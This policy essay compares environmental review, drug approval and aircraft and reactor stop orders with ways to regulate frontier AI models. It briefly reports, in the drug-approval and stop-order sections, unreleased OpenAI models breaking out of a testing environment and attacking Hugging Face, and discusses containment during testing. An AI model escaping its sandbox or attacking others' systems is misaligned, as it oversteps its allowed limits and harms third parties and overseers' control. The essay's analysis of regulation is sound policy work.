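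Yet NEPA has an advantage over ALARP because it requires agencies to consider the no-action alternative without presuming in its favour. ALARP's presumption in favour of safety measures forced company A in the earlier example to close. An AI standard could follow NEPA by requiring a developer to analyse non-release and leaving the choice to a test that counts everyone's benefits.

### How a narrow purpose removes the alternatives

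An agency can also weaken the comparison by defining the project's purpose narrowly. In the leading case, the port authority in Toledo, Ohio, planned to turn its airport into a cargo hub and bring jobs to the city. According to Quimbee's *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, a case summary, local residents and users of a nearby park formed a group to oppose the plan. The FAA defined its goal as helping to launch a hub in Toledo, and it studied only two options in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing.

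The D.C. Circuit accepted that choice of options in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), in an opinion by Clarence Thomas, then an appeals judge. The no-action alternative could not achieve the goal of creating a hub in Toledo, so it stayed in the statement as a point of comparison but had no real chance of being chosen. The narrow goal also ruled out intermediate options, such as a hub at another airport, which might have brought similar benefits with less harm to the park.

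The court said, however, that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that only one option can meet it, because the environmental impact statement would then be a formality. The agency also may not define the goal so broadly that the options become endless. It should consider both what the applicant wants and what Congress intended when it gave the agency its powers.

Courts have sometimes enforced this limit. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps had accepted that a dam in Illinois was meant to supply two water users from a single source. Another appeals court rejected that purpose because the Corps had never examined whether two separate sources could supply the users. Judges may be less willing to intervene after *Seven County*, although that case did not concern a project's purpose.

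An AI developer could define its purpose as releasing a particular model, and no other option would then meet it. HSE's exception for the "essence" of a business raises the same difficulty. If the purpose were instead to help hospitals find flaws in their software, the assessor would also have to consider keeping the old model, releasing the new one later or giving access only to hospitals.

The assessor might have to consider options that the developer cannot carry out. The case digest *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act* reports that in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), a case about oil and gas leases off Louisiana, the D.C. Circuit refused to limit the alternatives to measures the agency could adopt. By that standard, an assessor could ask whether a public laboratory might build a narrower tool for hospitals. The comparison would then be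 more useful to a government than to a developer, because a developer cannot order anyone to build the tool.

### What other people would do instead

Things can still change under a "no action" alternative. The White House council's older guidance, reposted as *What does the "no action" alternative include*, covers two situations. If an agency already manages land under a plan, no action means continuing with that plan. If someone proposes a new project, it means that the project does not go ahead. The guidance also addresses cases where no action would lead to "predictable actions by others". For example, oil from the Uinta Basin already travels by truck over mountain passes, so if the railway were refused, producers would go on extracting the oil and moving it by truck.

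Avelo, the only airline at Tweed, could sell just 162 of the 189 seats on its Boeing 737-800s because the runway was too short. Extending the runway looked cleaner than leaving it as it was because the FAA assumed that the same number of passengers would come either way. With a longer runway, they would travel on fewer, fuller flights, which would reduce most kinds of air pollution.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose every flight used a 737-800 and filled every available seat. Carrying 1.2 million passengers would take about 7,400 departures from the short runway and 6,350 from the longer one. But if the longer runway attracted another 200,000 passengers, the airport would again need about 7,400 departures.

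The project's opponents argued that extra capacity would attract more passengers and perhaps more airlines. The court deferred to the FAA, which had found no firm proposals from other airlines and expected any newcomers to compete for the same passengers. The opponents' evidence was also weak because it relied on an older forecast of at most about 114,000 passengers in 2022, a third of the actual number.

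It would be dangerous to apply the Utah and Connecticut decisions together to AI. In Utah, the regulator could leave out drilling and refining by other companies, although the railway might increase both. In Connecticut, the FAA could treat an airline's expected growth as happening anyway. A developer that copied both approaches could ignore the harmful products that others might build on its model, yet count the rival models that would appear without it in the no-action baseline, which would make its own model seem to add less harm. An AI standard should treat other people's conduct the same way when assessing the model's effects and the no-action alternative.

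### A no-action entry for a model

Canada's federal government already applies a simple version of this requirement to its own departments. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for departments that plan to automate decisions, has included a question about the consequence of not deploying the system. A department can often answer by describing how its staff would do the work without the system. The developer of a general-purpose model would need to say more, because its customers and competitors will react in ways it does not control.

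Suppose a developer has trained Model N, which can find and exploit flaws in software. A no-action entry for the first year after the planned release might read as follows, with invented figures.

> If we do not release Model N, customers will keep using Model M, which we will continue to sell. In our tests, Model M finds half as many software flaws as Model N, so hospitals and other customers will take longer to fix some of theirs. One competitor has announced a comparable model for release in six months. We estimate a 60% chance that it will meet this date, and if it does not, we expect no comparable model this year. Releasing Model N with our best available safeguards would enable about ten serious attacks during the year. If we do not release it, we expect about three, all using the competitor's model. These figures exclude the risk of theft or internal misuse, which will remain because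 our staff will continue to use Model N.

The estimate of three attacks assumes that the competitor's model is as dangerous as Model N, and that criminals who have one of the models gain nothing from the other. If the competitor releases its model after six months, the model enables five attacks in the rest of the year, and 60% of five is three. Other assumptions about the competitor give very different results.

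| What the competitor does | Attacks without Model N | Attacks prevented by not releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing this year | 0 | 10 |
| Has a 60% chance of releasing in six months | 3 | 7 |
| Certainly releases in six months | 5 | 5 |
| Releases on the same day | 10 | 0 |

Developers have an obvious incentive to choose the last row. A reasonable rule, suggested by the FAA's approach to new airlines, is that a developer should count a competitor's model only if the competitor has firm plans to release it. The developer should also count its own release plans. OpenAI soon replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so an entry for that model would have been badly wrong if it had assumed a year without a successor.

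A competitor's release also reduces the benefits of releasing Model N, because customers can use the other model instead. If the two models are equally useful and equally dangerous, the benefits and harms of releasing Model N shrink in the same proportion. A release that would do more harm than good without the competitor would therefore still do so with it.

A competitor's being less careful is a reason to release Model N only if the release would discourage the competitor from releasing its own model or help defenders repair their software in time. Suppose the competitor's model would enable 12 attacks in its six months on sale instead of five. If criminals would use that model whether or not Model N was available, releasing Model N would still add the five attacks of the first six months.

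Developers can also use each other's releases as an excuse for their own. If three companies each write that the other two will release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can conclude that holding back would prevent nothing. But if all three held back, they would prevent all ten attacks. A regulator that received all three entries could require each company to also estimate what would happen if the others held back too.

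## Refusing to authorise a medicine

Medicine regulators can prevent a product from being sold, whereas an environmental assessment can inform a decision about a project but cannot stop it. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator finds that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, a comparison regulators call the benefit-risk balance. The company must supply the evidence.

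When regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, they count what patients gain and ignore the company's lost sales. Under ALARP, by contrast, a company can cite its own lost profit as a reason not to adopt a safeguard, but not its customers' losses. The benefit-risk balance therefore resembles the justification test, except that regulators apply it to one product and one use at a time.

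*Certified Safe* recounts two disasters that led Congress to create and then strengthen the power to refuse a medicine. In 1937 S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which then had 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the US, Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

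Putting the burden of proof on companies also makes them learn more about their products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. The institute says that rich AI companies have no such incentive and often budget for regulatory fines as an ordinary expense.

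### How often regulators refuse

In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses each application and advises the European Commission, which makes the final decision. The committee has 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. In 2025 the whole process took 421 days on average, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. If the committee cannot agree that the benefit-risk balance is positive, it issues a negative opinion and gives its reasons. The company then has 15 days to request a re-examination.

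EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) reports 104 positive opinions, seven negative ones and 22 withdrawn applications. The agency's annual report counts 20 withdrawals before an opinion and attributes most of them to insufficient data. On either count, about a fifth of the applications were rejected or withdrawn, although the committee rejected only 6% of the medicines on which it gave an opinion. The rate may be higher for new medicines, because the 104 include 51 generics and biosimilars, which are versions of existing medicines. EMA's review stops more products than the British justification process for reactors has.

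When an American application does not meet the legal requirements, the FDA sends the company a "complete response letter". The company can add information and resubmit, which starts another cycle of review. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 and sent 19 of these letters about 18 others or earlier versions of the same applications. Of the 46 approved drugs, 39 passed in their first cycle and the other seven needed at least one more.

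A refusal is therefore often provisional. EMA's committee rejected Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, in 2025 but gave it a positive opinion in January 2026.

### Lecanemab

Lecanemab (Leqembi) is Eisai's antibody for early Alzheimer's disease. It reduces plaques of the protein amyloid beta in the brain. EMA (2024) recommended against authorising it in July 2024, then recommended authorising it for a narrower group of patients that November.

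In the main trial, 1,795 patients received either lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, the researchers measured how much each group had worsened on a dementia scale that runs from 0 to 18.

| | All patients | Patients with one or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the trial | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Worsening on placebo (points) | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Worsening on lecanemab (points) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
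| Difference (points) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

Across the whole trial, patients on lecanemab declined 27% less than those on placebo, but the difference was only 2.5% of the scale. The committee decided that this benefit was too small to outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some were serious. The risk was greatest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene.

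Eisai then proposed to exclude those people, who numbered 274 in the trial. If they made up the same share of the treated patients as of the whole trial, about a third of those given lecanemab had swelling and almost two-fifths had bleeds. On the same assumption, they seem to have gained almost nothing from the drug, though the group is too small to be sure. Among the remaining patients, 1.3% of those on placebo had swelling and 6.8% had bleeds. Lecanemab seems to have raised the rate of swelling by about eight percentage points and the rate of bleeds by about six.

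The committee accepted the narrower use with conditions. A controlled access programme must restrict the drug to the recommended patients, who need brain scans before treatment and before their fifth, seventh and 14th doses. Eisai must also run a safety study and an EU-wide registry of patients. In early 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information, and the committee did not change its advice. EMA also recommended another Alzheimer's drug, donanemab, in 2025, again excluding people with two copies of the gene.

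Between July and November, Eisai changed the use for which it sought approval, and the refusal gave it a strong reason to do so. The drug and the main trial stayed the same. A permanent refusal because of the danger to 15% of patients would also have denied the drug to the other 85%, for whom the committee found that its benefits outweighed its risks.

A regulator could treat a frontier model in the same way, by refusing general release and later accepting release to selected users. A genetic test identifies the patients whom lecanemab is most likely to harm, and they have every reason to cooperate. Selecting users for a model would be harder, because the developer would have to identify the people most likely to harm others, and they would have a strong motive to lie.

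### Approving a medicine before the evidence is complete

EMA can recommend a medicine on less complete data than usual if the medicine meets an unmet medical need. The company must produce the missing data after the medicine goes on sale. EMA recommended eight of these conditional approvals in 2025. It recommended two more medicines under "exceptional circumstances", a route for cases where nobody can collect complete data, such as when too few people have the disease.

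After approving a medicine, regulators keep checking whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The European Medicines Agency's database received over 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 possible new risks that year, and 26 of them led to changes in the information for doctors and patients.

Regulators can also take a medicine off the market because of new evidence. EMA's committee temporarily suspended Oxbryta, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in September 2024. It later recommended keeping the suspension because recent trials had found more sudden pain episodes and deaths among patients taking the drug. In other cases, new evidence leads regulators to relax the rules. EMA reduced the frequency of blood tests for patients on clozapine, an antipsychotic, after finding that their risk of a severe fall in white blood cells drops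 markedly over time.

Conditional approval suits a product whose harm largely stops when sales stop. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### Approving a harmful drug or delaying a good one

A regulator can make two opposite mistakes. It can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can keep a good drug from patients. Suppose a drug has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, approving it causes net harm H, and if it is good, approving it brings net benefit B. A regulator that must decide now, and treats both mistakes alike, should approve the drug if

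(1 − p)B > pH

or, equivalently, if p is less than B / (B + H). If B and H are equal, the regulator should approve any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. If it gives harm three times the weight of lost benefit, it should approve only when p is below 25%. At a weight of ten, the top of the range that Locke suggested for ALARP, the threshold falls to about 9%.

Waiting for more evidence can improve the estimate of p, but patients may die in the meantime. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, the EU's average wait of 421 days would lead to about 1,150 deaths that the drug could have prevented. EMA's faster procedure, which took 209 days on average in 2025, would halve that number.

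Regulators have a political reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can name it, while the families of people who died waiting for a good drug may never learn that it would have helped. Congress strengthened the FDA after the deaths in 1937 and again after thalidomide.

The evidence that regulators act on this fear is mixed. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review which found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU but only 8% in the US. The piece also mentions a device for detecting skin cancer that Europe and Australia authorised three years before the FDA did. These gaps suggest that the FDA is slower than its European counterparts, but they do not show whether the missing devices would have helped patients.

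For drugs, the FDA looks less cautious. It approved 32 of its 46 novel drugs in 2025 before any other country did, although companies may apply there first. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that tracks approvals, cites research that found first-cycle approval rates rose from roughly 50% in 2000–2012 to 87% in 2013–2023. A more lenient regulator could explain the rise, but so could better applications. These figures don't include how many good drugs regulators delayed or how many harmful ones they approved, so they don't show which mistake regulators are more willing to make.

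### How well the comparison fits a frontier model

A medicine regulator can compare benefits with risks because the company has specified who will take the drug and why. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for other purposes, but the regulator still has a definite use to assess. A general-purpose model has no such specified use, since it may write software, answer medical questions and help a criminal.

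The FDA distinguishes a general-purpose model from a medical product built on it. FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Under one option, developers could file confidential information about their general-purpose models for the FDA to consult when reviewing a device. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Kim (2026), a legal scholar, may find even this option too close to the existing rules. Kim argues that regulating medical AI as a device is a mistake because the theory of equivalence behind device regulation does not suit machine learning.

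A drug trial also has an agreed measure of success and a comparison group. Developers can run similar trials for particular uses of a model, such as helping doctors make diagnoses, and can separately test whether it finds flaws in software. But no single measure combines the results across all its uses, and nobody can give the model to half of society and withhold it from the other half. *Certified Safe* proposes replacing the single measure with a list of requirements, each with its own experiments, and identifies writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments as major challenges. Passing every item would show that a model met the safety requirements but not that its benefits outweighed the remaining risks, so the scheme is closer to certifying an aircraft than to approving a drug.

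The harm from a medicine is also easier to contain. It falls mainly on patients who have agreed to take the drug, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A misused model can harm people who have never heard of it. If a model could do a thousand times as much harm as good, it could be released under the formula above only if the probability of that harm were below about 0.1%. No existing test could establish that with much confidence.

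Requiring authorisation only before a model is sold would also have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the OpenAI models involved were unreleased and had broken out of a testing environment, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports. Drug regulation in the EU applies earlier, because companies need authorisation to run a clinical trial. AI regulation modelled on it should also require authorisation at an earlier stage.

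### Proposals for drug-style approval

Under one of the more practical proposals, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a regulator that was not satisfied with a model's test results could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This would work much like a complete response letter.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that companies should release powerful models only after they have "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). This standard is stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because regulators approve many drugs that are not safe, including lecanemab, if the benefits are large enough.

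The policy that followed was much weaker. Under the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, had criticised an earlier draft for giving the testing to the National Security Agency. Congress created the FDA, the public can read its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies work mostly in secret. This is a good objection to the White House's plan, but not to an approval system that Congress sets up openly.

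Other critics oppose approval itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA has held back promising medicines and that a similar system would hold back AI. Görgen reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, and preferred to strengthen American computer systems. But delaying the most capable American models would make it easier to strengthen those systems in time.

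Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, wants an approval system for AI. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that he argued in October that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. In November, according to Libnanews' *AI*, he proposed an international authority to which companies would submit evidence of a model's benefits and harms before release. This proposal is closer to medicine regulation than Hassett's because it covers benefits as well as harms.

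Politicians and companies have also proposed letting governments block models without creating a full approval system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want this power and a duty of care for AI companies. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment and let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar considers this inadequate and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

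Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model.

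Suppose independent evaluators cannot tell whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A drug-style rule would prohibit release until the developer had resolved the doubt, whereas Anthropic's draft would allow release because the government could not prove an imminent threat.

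## Orders that stop a technology already in use

A drug regulator decides whether to approve a drug before it goes on sale, but some dangers appear only once a technology is in use, so authorities also need powers to stop its use. British safety inspectors can halt dangerous work of almost any kind, and aviation and nuclear regulators can suspend approvals.

### Prohibition notices

Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity that the inspector believes involves "a risk of serious personal injury". The inspector can do this before anyone is injured and without finding a breach of the law. The section also covers activities "likely to be carried on", so the inspector can serve a notice before the activity starts.

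The notice must specify what creates the risk, and the activity may not continue until the company has fixed it. The notice can take effect immediately, and ignoring it is a crime. Section 22 does not mention cost, although a stoppage can be expensive and damage a company's reputation.

A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. The main authority on these appeals is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and concluded that corrosion had weakened the stairs and walkways to its helideck. One inspector tested a panel by hitting it with a firefighting axe. Chevron appealed against the resulting notice and sent the metalwork for testing that July. Everything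 passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had hit.

The inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what he knew, or should have known, when he served the notice. The Court of Appeal in England had taken that view in another case in 2015. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the tribunal must decide whether the risk existed at the time of the notice, and can use later evidence to do so. Chevron therefore won, even though the inspector had been "fully justified" in acting. Lady Black thought the ruling might even make inspectors less hesitant to serve notices, because an appeal can correct their mistakes.

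Under the ruling, an AI developer could use later tests in its appeal to show that its model had never been dangerous. Safeguards added after the notice would not help the appeal, because they would not change the earlier risk, but they could meet the notice's condition for restarting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had given the aircraft larger and heavier engines, which changed how it behaved close to a stall, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to Business Jet Traveler, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive on 7 November that a faulty reading from this sensor could force the aircraft into a dive. The FAA required airlines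 to revise their instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The airline grounded its other 737 MAX aircraft that day, and China grounded the model the next day. Regulators in dozens of countries followed while the FAA kept defending the aircraft's safety, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. On 13 March Boeing recommended a grounding, while still expressing "full confidence" in the aircraft, and the FAA ordered one the same day.

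FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded both models on the legal basis of an emergency, although the FAA did not claim to know what had caused the crashes. The FAA cited wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the crashes, so a shared cause was possible. The order does not discuss what grounding would cost the airlines. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing.

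Boeing was already working on a correction. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) lists planned changes to when MCAS activates, the sensor signal it uses and how strongly it can act, as well as new manuals and training. The finished software compares readings from two sensors instead of relying on one.

The FAA began lifting the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), airlines had to make the required corrections, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before using the aircraft again. FAA inspectors also planned to examine each newly built aircraft. Other countries made their own decisions, and China's grounding lasted until January 2023.

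Boeing's direct costs were about $20 billion. Some of that came from the crashes themselves, such as compensation to the victims' families, but suppose the grounding caused all of it. At £2 million a life and a disproportion factor of 10, a company could refuse to spend more than £20 million, or roughly $26 million, per death prevented under ALARP. The grounding would then pass the test only if it prevented about 770 deaths, or more than four crashes of the same size in 20 months. The fleet was growing quickly, so that many crashes were possible, but nobody could have known the number in March 2019. Under ALARP, the aircraft might well have kept flying.

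### The MD-11

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter broke away from the wing as the aircraft took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s, and on 8 November the FAA banned the type from flying.

Six days later the FAA extended the ban to the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engines hang from the wing in a similar way. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) counts 167 affected aircraft in the United States and reports "no definitive data" on the cost of inspecting and correcting them. Owners could fly the aircraft again only after inspecting and repairing them by a method the FAA had approved. The FAA did not approve a method for the MD-11 until May 2026, so for six months no owner could meet the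 condition.

Investigators found fatigue cracks around a bearing in the structure that holds the engine to the wing. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended detailed inspections years earlier, but UPS never required them. UPS blamed Boeing for wrongly advising that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight, and Boeing has admitted that it misjudged the risk. Any assessment that a duty-holder makes for itself is vulnerable to this kind of error. If UPS had made an ALARP assessment before the crash, it would probably have relied on Boeing's advice about the bearing and placed almost no value on the inspections.

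Boeing designed a new bearing, which FedEx helped to validate. Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, reports that airlines had to replace the part before flying and that FedEx's pilots took a refresher course. FedEx put the cost of the grounding at up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. The FAA let the MD-11 return even though Morgan McGarvey, a congressman from Kentucky, had asked it in April to ground the type permanently, citing the plane's service history as well as the crash.

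FedEx was flying 24 of its 28 MD-11s in early December 2026. It had just ordered 16 Boeing freighters and plans to retire the MD-11 by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). One of its MD-11s ran off a runway in Miami on 25 November without injuring anyone. The cause is unknown, so the accident is not yet evidence that the repair was inadequate.

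### Peach Bottom and the four orders compared

A regulator can also order a shutdown because of how people operate a machine. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom power station after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Before restarting, the company had to submit a plan for running the station safely and get the NRC's agreement. It replaced senior managers and retrained the operators, and the first of the two reactors restarted in 1989. In a separate case in 1987, the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection of the public requires.

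| Order | Trigger | Decision-maker | Weight given to cost | Duration | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition notice | Risk of serious injury, in an inspector's opinion | Inspector, with appeal to a tribunal | Section 22 does not mention it | Until the company complies or wins an appeal | Remove the stated causes of the risk |
| 737 MAX grounding | Similarities between two fatal crashes | FAA, for the United States | None in the order | 20 months | Corrected software, pilot training and maintenance |
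| MD-11 grounding | One fatal crash | FAA | None, and no reliable figures | Six months | Approved inspection and a new bearing |
| Peach Bottom shutdown | Operators asleep on duty | NRC | None in deciding what adequate protection requires | About two years | Approved plan, with new managers and retrained staff |

Each of the four orders stopped a technology until someone removed a particular danger, on the presumption that the technology itself was permissible. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX without asking whether another short-haul airliner was needed, and the NRC did not reconsider whether nuclear power was justified after some operators had fallen asleep. A stop order is like a safeguard in that it does not depend on the benefits of the activity, whereas a justification decision does.

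But none of these orders depends on an ALARP weighing either, probably mainly because the authority has to act before it understands the danger. In March 2019 the FAA could not have put a number on the risk of another crash, so it had nothing to compare with the airlines' losses. Ignoring cost is also easier to defend when a stop is meant to be temporary, though a temporary stop can become very expensive, as the 737 MAX grounding did.

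One objection is that these orders show what a regulator may do, but not what a company must do without being told. The same objection applies to ONR's expectation that a plant stops when the risk is unacceptable. The companies' own conduct partly answers it. Ethiopian Airlines, UPS and FedEx all grounded aircraft themselves, and Boeing recommended the American grounding of the 737 MAX, so stopping was among the measures they considered. This supports treating a delay to a model as a safeguard, but gives little support for treating a permanent stop as one.

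### Stops that became permanent

UPS never flew its MD-11s again. In January 2026, months before the FAA approved a repair, it announced that it would scrap all 27 (FreightWaves, *FedEx prepares to reactivate grounded MD-11 fleet in May*). It sold them to a company that removes the engines and electronics and crushes the rest (Up in the Sky, *Jaar na dodelijke crash*, 2026).

UPS and FedEx faced the same defect and the same order. FedEx needed its aircraft back to meet rising demand for cargo, while UPS decided to retire its aircraft, which were already old. The order affected UPS's decision because UPS would have had to wait, and then pay for repairs, before it could earn anything more from them. The less useful life an aircraft has left, the less likely it is that returning it to service will be worth the money.

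AI models have much shorter commercial lives than aircraft. OpenAI took about two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, so a suspension as long as the MD-11's grounding could end a model's commercial life even if the regulator intended to let it return.

Germany's oldest nuclear reactors closed permanently for a different reason, after politicians asked whether the country should use nuclear power at all, which is the question at issue in justification. The government first had the reactors shut down in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, for a three-month review of whether they were safe enough. An ethics commission then advised that Germany could replace nuclear power with less risky sources of energy, and that summer parliament withdrew eight reactors' permission to generate electricity.

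### Stopping an AI model

If a model runs on the developer's own computers, a regulator could stop its use faster than it could ground any aircraft, because the developer can switch the model off for every customer at once. All copies of the model are identical, so they share any defect. The regulator could also extend the order to models built from the same base, much as the FAA extended its grounding of the MD-11 to the DC-10.

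Suddenly withdrawing a model might be dangerous if a hospital depended on it. The FAA let aircraft in flight land, and a prohibition notice can take effect after a stated period. An order against a model could similarly give essential users a few days to switch to an older one.

A stop order can be fully effective only before the developer publishes the model's weights. In March 2019 the FAA could list the 59 operators that flew the world's 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Nobody can compile such a list for a model that anyone may download, and an order to the developer would not affect the copies. A regulator could tell companies to stop hosting the model, but that would inconvenience ordinary users more than a criminal running it on his own machine.

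The trigger for grounding an aircraft is also a poor model for AI. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash and grounded it after the second. If an AI model could help someone kill many thousands of people, a regulator that waited for even one attack would act too late. The attacker may also leave no sign of which model he used, whereas a crash leaves wreckage to investigate. An AI regulator would need a power closer to the prohibition notice, which an inspector can serve because of a risk alone.

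Specifying the condition for restart may be even harder. Boeing could trace the MD-11's failure to a bearing and make a better one. A developer that retrains a model to remove one dangerous behaviour may not know exactly why the behaviour arose or whether the training has introduced another. Peach Bottom is a closer precedent, because the NRC had to judge whether people would behave differently rather than check a new part. Even so, the NRC could watch the operators at work, and if their managers had really changed, the operators had little reason to behave well only during an inspection.

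A regulator would have to decide what the developer may do during the stop. The FAA allowed test flights because Boeing could not have corrected the 737 MAX without them, and a developer would likewise need to run its model to fix it. But the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a testing environment, so the regulator would have to make secure containment a condition of testing. Enforcement would also be weaker than in aviation. An airline that defies a grounding can lose its operating certificate, but Britain does not license AI developers, so a regulator could not impose the same penalty on them.

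## What not training, not releasing and restricting access each prevent

A regulator that wants to stop an AI model has to specify which of the developer's activities must end. If it only bans sales, staff could still use the model, and even if it bans use, thieves could still steal the weights. A developer that voluntarily holds a model back also has to choose which activities to end.

A model can cause harm in four main ways. Outside users can misuse it, and thieves can steal its weights and run it without safeguards. The model can also damage other people's systems while the developer is training or testing it, or later while staff use it for practical work. The table shows how much of this harm five options prevent for a single model whose weights the developer has not published.

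| Option | Misuse by outside users | Theft of weights | Harm in training and testing | Harm in internal use | Reversible? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Yes, by training later | All the model's benefits, minus the cost of training |
| Stopping a run | Prevents | Leaves saved copies at risk | Prevents further harm | Prevents, if staff do not use saved copies | Yes, from a saved copy | Delay and idle computers |
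| Withholding release | Prevents, unless someone steals the model | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Yes | Lost sales and customers' benefits |
| Restricted access | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Mostly | Excluded customers and the work of vetting |
| Release with some capabilities disabled | Reduces, for those capabilities | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Mostly | Legitimate work that needs those capabilities |

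None of the options protects anyone from the developer's other models or from its competitors' models.

### Not training, and stopping a run

Only not training prevents all four kinds of harm, because the other options all leave a complete or partial copy of the model in existence. But it also gives up benefits that do not depend on release. For example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib say they have verified the proof. Other mathematicians can use the proof without having the model, but it might not exist yet if Anthropic had never trained the model.

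Some people in the industry would accept losses of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others believe researchers can work out how to control them. If those researchers need strong models for their experiments, ending training would also slow their work. The sources are anonymous and neither company has announced that it will stop training, so the article is better evidence of which options the companies are discussing than of how dangerous the models are.

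Anthropic has taken a milder step. It postponed the pre-training of a recent model, the first stage of training, to improve security.

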